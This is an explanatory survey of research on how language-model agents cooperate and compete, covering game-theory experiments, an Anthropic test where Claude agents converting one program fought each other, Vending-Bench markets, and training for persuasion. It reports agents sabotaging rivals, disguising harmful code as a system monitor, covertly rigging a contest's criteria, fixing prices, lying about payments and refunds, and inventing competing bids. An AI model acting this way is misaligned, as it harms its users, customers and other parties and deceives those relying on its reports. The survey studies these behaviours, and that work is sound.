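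The four plain models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 in the human experiment that the game was based on. The reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions, while the plain models never contributed that little. When the researchers varied the rules and reworded the prompt as a story, o1-mini and the plain model Llama 3.3 70B behaved mostly as before.

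However, another OpenAI model, o3-mini, contributed more when it reasoned more. Across three increasing levels of reasoning effort, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, while its average payoff per round fell from 43.7 to 41.5 to 37.0. The last figure is below the 40 that each agent would have got if nobody had contributed or fined anyone. Payoffs probably fell because fines became more common relative to rewards. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, while a fine removes 1 token from the sender and 3 from the target. The figures for the highest effort come from a single run, so they may be a fluke.

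### Better calculation or a different character?

One explanation for these results is that reasoning helps a model find the dominant action, while plain models cooperate because they answer before noticing the temptation to defect. Llama 3.3, the most generous model that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested, gave a rationale that supports this. It wrote that contributing all its tokens would raise the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. But in a group of seven, each contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to its owner. Contributing therefore lowered Llama's payoff unless the others rewarded it, so some of its generosity seems to have been a mistake.

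Another explanation is that training a plain model to reason also changes its disposition. Li and Shirado speculate that reasoning techniques may carry over a competitive outlook from earlier work on games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. Their comparison of o1 with GPT-4o cannot separate the two explanations, because the models differ both in their training and in how long they reason before answering.

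A test on a single model can. When Li and Shirado asked GPT-4o to write out 15 steps of reasoning before choosing, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%, not far above o1's 20%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut cooperation by more than half. The model's training was the same throughout, so most of the gap between GPT-4o and o1 can arise without any change in disposition. (A request to reconsider may also hint that the first answer was wrong.)

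But in one trial, the last of the five steps GPT-4o set itself was to ensure self-interest, although nobody had asked it to. Similarly, o1-mini explained its free-riding in a game without a stated goal by writing that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Dominance determines what a player should do only if the player cares about its own points. These models supplied that goal themselves and then reasoned from it correctly.

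Results from the dictator game support the same conclusion. All four reasoning versions gave away less than the plain ones, even though it takes no reasoning to see that giving away points leaves a player with fewer. Reasoning seems to have made the models attend more to their own score, not just shown them how to raise it. However, Claude 3.7 still cooperated in 96% of prisoner's dilemmas when it reasoned first, so reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model adopt a selfish goal. The goal it adopts presumably depends on its training.

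Training probably determines the goal a model assumes when nobody gives it one, and reasoning probably makes its choice follow more closely from that goal. The contrast between plain and reasoning models may also have been temporary, since Tewolde and colleagues found in 2026 that recent models defect in single-round dilemmas with or without reasoning.

### When the past stays in view

Liu and colleagues ran a larger comparison of the same models with and without reasoning. They told seven open models to maximise their long-run payoff, had each play copies of itself for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the models could see. The table shows how often each model cooperated in their prisoner's dilemma, which had the same payoffs as Li and Shirado's.

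| Model | No history, no reasoning | No history, reasoning | One past round visible, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.9% | 2.7% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 87.0% | 47.4% | 99.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.8% | 42.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 36.0% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 100% | 54.4% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 100% | 37.2% | 100% |

If neither player can see past rounds, neither can return a favour, so a player who wants points should defect. Reasoning moved every model toward defection in this case. When players can see one past round, they can reward each other for cooperating, and reasoning led the same models to cooperate. Reasoning therefore increased cooperation only when cooperating could earn a player more points, as one would expect of players trying to follow their instructions.

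The high cooperation rates in the first column are not good evidence of kindness, because the answers Llama 3.3 and Qwen gave without reasoning depended heavily on the game. Liu and colleagues also used a trust game in which mutual cooperation paid 10 each, mutual defection paid 4 each, and one of the players could get 20 by defecting alone. Without history or reasoning, both models never cooperated in this game, although they had always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

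Liu and colleagues found that cooperation declined as the visible record of past rounds grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, even though a longer record could give a player more evidence that its partner can be trusted. Some declines were small, and five of the seven models cooperated almost without exception in the prisoner's dilemma at every length from one round to 80. Others were large. GPT-OSS-20B went from 92.1% cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with two visible rounds to 20.6% with 80. In the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B went from 92.7% to 7.3%. Its average payoff fell from 9.8 to 4.8, so it also did worse at the goal it had been given, which was to maximise its own payoff.

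Liu and colleagues explain that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and both stay in the record. They soon drop out of the record shown to a model that sees only two rounds, which has much the same effect as forgiveness, while a model that sees 80 rounds keeps retaliating in response to them. To check that the content of the record was responsible and not its length, the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested.

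Reasoning often made the problem worse. With 80 visible rounds of the trust game, Llama 3.3 cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly and 6.9% when it reasoned first, the largest difference that Liu and colleagues highlight. There were exceptions. In a public goods game with 80 visible rounds, reasoning raised the share of decisions in which Gemma contributed from 0% to 53%.

Training could change the direction of the reasoning. Liu and colleagues gave Mistral 7B a fairly small amount of further training on explanations from the public goods game that looked ahead to long-term benefits. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which was not part of the training. The researchers selected the explanations for their style, but 98% of them ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may have learned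 to cooperate as well as to look ahead.

### Copies of one model

In the studies by Liu and colleagues and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, every agent in a game was a copy of the same model. Copies tend to act alike, which can help or hurt cooperation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply lowered their rewards. Anthropic gives no numbers or prompt for this game, so readers can't tell how often this happened or what the agents had been told to do.

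Similarity could have helped these agents. Two players who are certain to make the same move in the example dilemma get 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect, so both should prefer to cooperate. But this works only if each agent recognises the similarity and takes it into account when it chooses. The readable programs that cooperated only with exact copies of themselves did this. Agents that merely share a habit of defecting at a certain point will all defect together, so none of them will have a cooperator to exploit.

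### What a score in a game reveals about an agent at work

If a model defects after being told to maximise its own points, that is not evidence that it would cheat a supplier when given an ordinary task. The result still matters in practice, because people give agents narrow instructions, such as getting the lowest price, and may forget to mention what else they care about. An agent that assumes the stated goal is all its users want will then defect when they would not want it to.

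Games without a stated goal are better evidence of a model's own inclinations, but the model still has to guess what the researchers want from it. If the text mentions little besides points, the model may guess that points are what matters. In real work, an agent usually knows whom it serves and what the task is for, and it may be able to ask.

High cooperation rates should be interpreted with the same caution. If a model contributes because it has miscalculated its own payoff, its cooperation may disappear once it calculates correctly. Experiments that change one thing while keeping the model and the game fixed are more informative, such as those that asked GPT-4o to reason first or showed GPT-OSS-20B a longer record of past interactions. Both changes lowered cooperation. They also brought the experiments closer to ordinary use, because deployed agents normally reason before they act and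 often keep long records.

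## How do well-behaved models act when they are given rivals?

Testing a model alone does not show what it will do when another agent's task interferes with its own. Researchers can test this by putting different models into the same conflict, so that differences in the outcome come from the models and not the incentives. They can also compare how one model acts with and without rivals, which shows the effect of the situation.

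### Three agents and one program

Anthropic made the first kind of comparison in its August 2026 report, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. In each episode, three copies of a Claude model had to convert the same Python program, which ran on a fourth machine, each to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, no copy knew that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

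Each agent was faithful, but the program could end up in only one of the three languages.

All the models soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage the other agents while protecting their own work. They repeatedly shut down the others' programs, blocked their access to the machine and planted harmful code that looked like another agent's. Their methods grew more aggressive as the conflict went on.

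Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that in tests before its release, the model took far fewer reckless and destructive actions than its predecessor. When outside testers compared models from several developers, it appeared to be the best-aligned publicly available model by nearly every measure. Yet in the August experiment, an Opus 4.8 agent planned to make a program that attacked the other agents' work look like a routine system monitor.

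Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended.

| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent took away the others' access |
| Passivity | All agents but one refused to go on |
| Truce | All agents agreed on a way to stop |
| Not settled | The agents were still fighting when time ran out |

Episodes with Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, ended in a truce 98% of the time. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview settled within two hours.

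Agents that made a truce had usually worked out that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They left apologies alongside the code, removed their harmful programs and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity while it had "behaved badly".

The 98% figure measures only how the episodes ended. Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace with them. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating and can resort to force more quickly.

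Like a truce, a win by one agent avoids conflict in the sense used here. If the winner locks out the others and finishes its work, its user gets the program in the requested language, and no other outcome is better for all three users. An endless fight is a conflict because it can leave all three users without a working program, whereas drawing lots at the start would have given each of them a one-in-three chance of getting the right language, without the damage.

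### A contest instead of a fight

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest. Each would write a version of the program in its own language, and the best-performing version would stay.

The contest was less neutral than it looked. In one episode, the agent working in Rust expected its language to win a test of measurable performance. It privately called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and looked for criteria that would seem fair to the others but favour Rust. It reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The others accepted the contest, lost and handed over the program.

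Powell warned that the loser of an agreed draw might still fight, but the losers here kept the agreement even though no outsider enforced it. Selfish players could not count on this much cooperation, which spared everyone further sabotage.

But to settle the dispute, the losing agents gave up their users' instructions. The agents chose speed as the test without knowing whether their users would approve. A user might have wanted Go because everyone on the team knew it, in which case speed was the wrong criterion. Asking a human to decide, as agents did in many other truces, avoids this problem if someone is available to answer.

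### Values, skill or missing information

Anthropic suspects that a peaceful settlement depends partly on whether a model considers what the other agents are thinking and how they will react. It says Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals, and so kept escalating in the name of their instructions. Anthropic suspects it also matters whether a model that can work for hours without supervision has the judgement to stop and ask when its instructions no longer make sense.

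Every model started fighting, perhaps because they all had the same incentives. Those incentives cannot explain why Mythos 5 then made peace and Opus 4.6 usually did not, so the choice of model had a large influence on how the fighting ended.

The models may behave differently because of their skill as much as their values. In another of Anthropic's experiments, up to 80 copies of a model worked towards a common goal, building a computer game. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 also did badly at this. In the largest groups they proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few were added, and the changes often conflicted. Newer models completed most of theirs. A model that cannot coordinate with agents that share its goal will probably also struggle to make peace with rivals.

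Missing information also contributed to the fighting, because an agent that doesn't know about the others can easily mistake a colleague's work for an attack. The agents began every episode without knowing about each other, so the results do not show how much less they would have fought if they had been told, for example, that "two other agents have been asked to convert this program."

A separate experiment shows that agents can do damage without any hostility. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. To get their own jobs through, the agents flooded the system with automatic requests, sent up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but expects its success to depend on the agents'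 instructions and the model's willingness to collaborate.

The experiment with three languages also tested only one developer's models, and each agent faced copies of itself. Copies may make peace more easily, because a proposal that seems reasonable to one will probably seem reasonable to the others. A Mythos 5 agent facing two Opus 4.6 agents, for example, might offer a truce that neither accepts.

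### The same models alone and in a market

Vending-Bench is a simulation made by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. In Vending-Bench Arena, models, usually four at a time, run businesses at the same location and compete for the same customers. Each model can see its rivals' prices and stock, email its rivals, and send them money or goods.

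*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) compared how 12 models did alone and against competitors in the Arena. The models' average profit was $3,076 alone and $1,447 in the Arena. Nine models earned less in the Arena and three earned slightly more, with the largest drops among the developers' leading models. Competition had no consistent effect on how long the businesses survived.

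The models' profits could fall even if they behaved well. Four honest sellers that share the same customers would probably earn less than one seller with no competitors, and their customers might pay less. Li and colleagues do not attribute the fall in profits to dishonest messages.

The study of the agents' conduct covered 2,583 emails between competitors in 20 simulated years, involving 13 models. An email counted as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat, or a proposal to coordinate prices or divide up the market. Ordinary price cuts and agreements between competitors to buy supplies together did not count.

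A language model first labelled each email without being told which models had written and received it. A program then checked factual claims in the emails, such as "I sent you the payment", against the simulation's records. Of the emails, 12.6% were misaligned. The rate was 11.5% when the researchers repeated the process with a Google model and 10.4% with an OpenAI model. Misaligned emails appeared in all 20 simulations, and 59 of the 79 businesses sent at least one.

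The true rate could be higher. When one of the researchers labelled 50 emails by hand, the first model's labels matched on 46 of them, but the model caught only four of the seven emails that the researcher considered misaligned (about 57%). Seven emails are too few to correct the rate reliably.

### Mistakes and lies

About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims. Many of these may have been mistakes, because an agent can lose track of what it has paid or delivered in the long record of a year's business. The researchers looked for signs of intent in summaries of the reasoning before each email. They found explicit intent in 33 of the 218 misaligned emails that had summaries, mostly in proposals to collude, but in none of the 131 emails with false claims.

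A model may have been lying even when its summary shows no intent to deceive. In another 69 emails, which had looked harmless, the summaries showed that the sender was knowingly misrepresenting something. The count of misaligned emails therefore includes some honest errors and misses some deliberate deception.

The senders could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their bank records. In 73% of these cases, the sender had looked at the records within the previous simulated day and still got the facts wrong. Careless statements like these can cause conflict without any bad intent. If Row wrongly says that it has paid, Column may take this for a lie and stop cooperating.

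An agent can keep its promises while carrying out a plan that harms customers. Agents kept 56.9% of the promises to send money or goods that they made in misaligned emails, compared with 31.5% of such promises in neutral emails.

Agents were more likely to send a misaligned email to a competitor that had recently sent them one. If one of the competitor's last five emails was misaligned, the odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high. For an agent with a 10% chance of sending one, that raises the chance to about 15%. The effect was smaller but still present when the researchers compared each agent only with itself, which suggests that misaligned agents writing to each other don't fully explain it.

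Agents that were low on stock also sent more misaligned emails, although this result was weaker when other models labelled the emails. Falling revenue had no clear effect. Misaligned emails became less common as the year went on, although one might expect selfish agents to behave worse near the end, when they had less to lose from a bad reputation.

These patterns suggest that an agent's conduct depends on its situation and on whom it deals with. They do not show that competitors make a model less honest than it would be alone, because Li and colleagues compared profits and survival in the two settings but counted misaligned messages only in the Arena. A direct test would apply the same checks to the emails each model sends to suppliers when it has no competitors.

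The instructions may also matter. Li and colleagues found no instructions to deceive or collude in the request records they could read, and the agents' task was to run a profitable business. But *Andon Labs*, a page on the company's tests, quotes a prompt for Mythos Preview saying that only the most profitable agents would continue after a year and that the others would be shut down. Such a prompt brings the game closer to zero-sum. In the example dilemma, two agents that care only about finishing ahead gain nothing if both their payoffs rise from 1 to 2.

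### More capable models were not more honest

Li and colleagues ranked the 12 models by how much profit they made alone and found almost no relation between this rank and their share of misaligned emails (a correlation of −0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1). More capable models also did not send more misaligned emails to weaker ones. With only 12 models, though, a correlation would have to be about 0.6 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could have missed a moderate relation.

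In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, the newer models were much better at ending a fight. The two results are compatible. An agent cannot finish its task while the sabotage continues, so one that understands this has a reason to stop. In a market, a better understanding may reveal ways to profit from misleading a competitor. The studies also measure different things, since a Mythos 5 agent could behave badly for an hour and still end in a truce.

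Although the models all had the same goal, the share of their emails that were misaligned ranged from 3.5% for one model to 38.1% for another. Some of these rates are based on few emails (one model sent only 21), but they suggest that the profit motive does not determine how honest an agent will be. Differences between versions from the same developer were much larger than differences between developers' averages. Something that changes from one version to the next must therefore affect their behavior, and Anthropic has described one such change.

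### Claude before and after a change in training

Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Anthropic partly explains Opus 4.7's behaviour in the Opus 4.8 system card. It had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and later discovered that this training had "inadvertently contributed" to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. It left the training out of Opus 4.8.

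Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no instances of the deception or power-seeking that earlier models had shown. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and threatened competitors with a price war if they did not keep to the agreement. Removing the training therefore coincided with the end of only some of the misconduct.

This is better evidence for the influence of training than a comparison between developers would be, because the two models are successive versions and played the same game. But Opus 4.8 may differ from Opus 4.7 in other ways. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model identically except for the business training.

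Anthropic's explanation refers to the version of Vending-Bench without competing businesses. Opus 4.7 became dishonest even in that version, since it still had suppliers to bargain with and customers who wanted refunds. Competitors add the opportunity to form a cartel or to control another business's supplies. A model that looks honest when it runs a business alone can therefore still fix prices once it has competitors.

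Opus 4.8 also earned less when it ran a business alone. Both models could reason at different levels of effort, and they ended the year with these balances.

| Model | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Anthropic says Opus 4.8 fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. According to Andon Labs, the model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did and paid about twice as much for its goods. In one run it spent more than $9,000 on a worthless membership.

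Honesty explains at most part of the difference. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 reasoned so much that the simulation had to condense its record of past events more than twice as often, which Andon Labs suspects made it forget things. At high effort, the gap between the models shrinks from about $7,900 to $2,200. Falling for scams is also a separate failing from refusing to lie, and the training that Anthropic removed had covered both business skills and resistance to hostile agents.

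A model can be hard to fool without being aggressive. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a model had to choose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the model that a source might be unreliable. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when that source lied often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Mythos 5 was also the model that nearly always ended the fight over the program with a truce.

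Honesty may not be a disadvantage in the Arena either. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that his company's model won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman has an interest in the result, but if he is right, a model can win without dishonesty even though the Arena rewards some kinds of it.

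### Good conduct for the wrong reason

Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 refused to act unethically, it seemed to do so more because of the possible consequences than because the act was wrong. In one case it decided not to raise prices together with a competitor because this was "risky and probably against the rules". An older model, Sonnet 4.5, had written that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

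When a penalty seems likely, a selfish agent can make the same choice as one that values cooperation, but it will stop cooperating when it thinks it can escape the penalty. Opus 4.8 went ahead with a cartel after concluding that the simulation allowed competitors to coordinate prices. Clean behaviour under one set of rules is therefore weak evidence about an agent's values.

The August experiment supports this caution. Opus 4.8 had shown no deception in Vending-Bench, but it disguised its programs when two other agents were trying to undo its work. The model could still deceive rivals when different tactics were useful, whatever Anthropic had removed from its training.

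The improvement in Vending-Bench also did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5, a later and more capable model, planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies and then control that competitor's prices. The model also told a supplier about a cheaper offer that did not exist. In an Arena match against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices.

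Claude Opus 5 then competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of how Sol persuaded the others not to sell drinks for less than $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. All three were paying $1.50 a bottle. If they shared the customers equally at $2.15, each would make about 22 cents per customer in the market. If every customer went to the cheapest seller, Sol would make 64 cents per customer until the others responded.

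All three models faced the same temptation, but Vending Times (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These counts measure how far competitors could rely on each model, not how much harm it did, because customers benefit when a seller breaks a price-fixing agreement.

Some of Opus 5's other conduct is harder to excuse. According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't disclose this for a week, while Kimi K3 lost out to two cheaper competitors. Opus 5 also offered competitors bulk discounts if they let it set their prices, and ignored complaints from customers who were owed refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds that it invented bids from other suppliers.

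Days earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 had reported "no new concerning alignment properties" in the model. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had also found a lower rate of deception than in its other recent models. Both findings may be accurate, because most of the deception could appear only when a model has competitors and a profit to maximise. Tests without those conditions would then miss it.

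The model may also have treated the Arena as a game in which bluffing is allowed. Andon Labs noticed that Opus 4.8 often knew it was in a simulation, and a model that believes nobody can get hurt may do things it would refuse to do in a real business. But Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs warned, according to TechFeed, that nobody has established whether models distinguish simulations from real work as reliably as people distinguish video games from life.

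## Does training or selection for winning make agents worse?

Claude Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 in the vending simulation but earned less when it ran a business alone. Whatever the reason, a customer who looked only at profit would have kept the older model. If enough customers choose this way, agents that do whatever it takes to succeed could replace better-behaved ones, even if every developer starts with good intentions.

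Hendrycks (2023) bases the argument of *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet all three, because companies will adapt agents to their own needs, build new versions from old ones and imitate whatever sells.

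Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it does better whenever breaking the law is profitable and nobody notices. Its company grows, and rivals copy the agent. This can happen even if nobody wants a selfish agent. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent spread at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. He concludes that even if some developers build altruistic agents, less altruistic ones will outcompete them.

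Lewontin's conditions imply that the mix of agents will change, but they do not determine the direction. Having more options is not always an advantage, because other players may refuse to deal with an agent that is free to cheat them.

### Cooperators in a mixed population

Suppose many principals use agents that play the example dilemma with partners they meet at random. Some agents always cooperate and the rest always defect. If *x* is the share of cooperators, a cooperator earns 2*x* on average and a defector earns 1 + 2*x*, so the average over all agents is 1 + *x*. Principals gradually switch to the type that earns more. The standard model of this process, called replicator dynamics, makes each type's share grow at a rate equal to its own payoff minus the average. For cooperators, this gives

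d*x*/d*t* = *x*(2*x* − (1 + *x*)) = −*x*(1 − *x*)

which is negative as long as both types are present. The ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by a factor of about 2.72 in each unit of time. If 90% of agents cooperate at first, the ratio is 9 to 1. After five units it is about 0.06 to 1, so only about 6% still cooperate, and the average payoff has fallen from 1.9 to 1.06. How long a unit lasts depends on how fast principals switch.

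This result depends on random meetings. Suppose instead that an agent meets its own type with probability *r* and a randomly chosen agent otherwise. A cooperator then earns 2*r* + 2(1 − *r*)*x*, and a defector earns 1 + 2(1 − *r*)*x*. The difference is 2*r* − 1 whatever the share of cooperators, so cooperators spread if *r* is above 1/2 and die out if it is below. A cooperator always gives up 1, but its chance of receiving 2 from a partner is higher than a defector's by *r*. If *r* is 0.6, cooperators grow from 10% of the population to 50% in about 11 units of time.

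Agents might meet their own type more often if firms using the same software trade mainly with each other, or if cooperators can choose their partners, as Skyrms's stag hunters did. Rules that make defection unprofitable would also change which type spreads.

### Values that others can see

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes economic research that treats preferences as traits that spread or disappear because of the behaviour they cause. In these models, concern for others can survive if other agents can see it.

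Suppose caring agents cooperate with each other and defect against selfish agents, and everyone can tell which is which. Two caring agents get 2 each, and any other pair gets 1 each. If *x* is now the share of caring agents, they average 1 + *x* while selfish agents average 1. Caring agents therefore spread from any starting share, but slowly while they are rare and seldom meet each other. They take about ten units of time to grow from 10% of the population to half.

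Now suppose all the selfish agents pose as caring ones, a caring agent sees through the disguise with probability *d*, and it never mistakes a caring agent for a fake. A caring agent then earns 2*x* + *d*(1 − *x*), and a fake earns (3 − 2*d*)*x* + 1 − *x*. Caring agents spread only if *d* is above 1/(1 + *x*). When nearly all agents are caring, detecting a little over half of the fakes is enough. When only 10% are caring, they have to detect about 91%. So an established population of caring agents can keep fakes out with much weaker detection than a few newcomers need to spread.

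An agent might change its own values to get others to cooperate with it. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine an advanced AI that promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Alice can foresee that once she has done so, the AI will gain nothing by giving her the reward. The AI therefore serves its original goals better if it visibly gives itself a strong dislike of breaking its word, because Alice will then cooperate. This reason to change applies only if others can at least partly observe the change and the AI depends on how they treat it, so it doesn't apply to an AI strong enough to ignore everyone else.

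Visibility can favour vengeful or stubborn agents as well as kind ones. A visible taste for revenge can deter attackers, and in Chicken a visibly stubborn player makes the other swerve. Miller and colleagues expect that under intense competition, AIs would converge on almost the same values, those that best influenced other agents, and would keep little of their original goals. A designer who relied on this process would get agents that others found worth dealing with, but these may not be the agents the designer wanted.

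### Training a model to win an audience

Training can select for success much faster than a market can. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience by writing sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful. For each description, biography or article, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them.

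El and Zou used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on whichever of two versions most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discards the other. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of both versions. They then had each trained model compete with its untrained original on new items and used GPT-4o to check for harmful content. The results below are for text feedback, which won slightly more on average.

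| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

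El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across all measures and both training methods, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. In the two exceptions, Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more often.

Most of the increases are small. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is the change from 1.66% to 4.79% in the last row, or about three more posts in every hundred. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The Llama model that gained 6.3 percentage points in sales misrepresented products only 5.7% more often (2.41% of pitches, up from 2.28%), which is within the variation between repeated checks.

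Deception also can't explain much of the success in sales. Even if every additional misleading pitch in the first row had won, instead of half of them, Llama's win rate would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points, but it rose by 5.9. Unless GPT-4o missed a great many false claims, most of the gain came from pitches that were more appealing without being more misleading. A human check matched GPT-4o's judgments on 18 of 20 sales pitches. A seller could probably filter out the false claims and keep nearly all the extra sales.

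The results also depended on the type of audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies, the models again learned to win, and misrepresentation and populism again rose. But disinformation in the election task did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This supports using simulated buyers to predict sales, but it does not show whether training on real buyers' choices would make a model equally deceptive. The simulated buyers saw only the pitches and never received the product. In one case, a trained model claimed that a watch case was silicone, a detail missing from the original description. A real buyer who received a plastic one could return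 it and warn others. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may punish invented claims. They also compared trained models only with untrained ones, so part of the increase may come from further training of any kind and not from competition.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Agents can also adapt without further training. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language models bid for contracts in 50 scenarios, from technical consulting to retail services. Each bidder knew its true abilities, costs and timetable, but the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said. After a session, an agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions once. GPT-4o also served as an auditor, which saw the true profiles and counted the false claims.

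When the instructions did not mention deception, the six models' average win rate rose from about 6% before the rewrite to 37% after it, and the average share of turns containing deception rose from 48% to 63%. The agents had already deceived the client in 84% to 94% of sessions before the rewrite. After rewriting without guidance, they recognised all their own deceptive sessions when asked, so these were not careless errors like those that seemed common in the vending-machine emails.

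Ying and colleagues argue that deception wins because it works in more situations. They took instructions that agents had developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max won every contract with instructions they had developed under guidance to deceive. Qwen won 67% with instructions developed under guidance to be honest. With the original instructions, agents won between 11% and 22%.

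However, the guidance to be honest did not always make agents honest. The auditor counted more than five false claims per session from Gemini and Kimi-K2 with this guidance, compared with about 3.7 without any guidance. For these two models, the experiment therefore compares two ways of deceiving more than honesty with deception.

*Evolving Deception* calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone uses it. Showing this would require a population in which honest and deceptive agents compete over many generations, not a single rewrite by one agent.

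### What the market pays for

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built such a population to study accuracy instead of deception. In each of 25 rounds, 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their instructions, answered an arithmetic question with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose instructions were reworded from those of one of the five most profitable agents.

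One version of the market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer. Another had no fines but charged 1 for every token (a word fragment, the unit in which a model writes). In a neutral version without money, the researchers removed two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times.

| Market | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
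| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that used 309 per answer went bankrupt in the fifth round. One that used 160 lasted until the seventeenth, which gave its instructions more chances to spread. Models calculate better when they write out their working, so the agents that saved tokens also got more answers wrong. By the end, their instructions contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory". Nobody had told the agents how the market paid them or that they could go bankrupt, so they could not have been scheming to save money.

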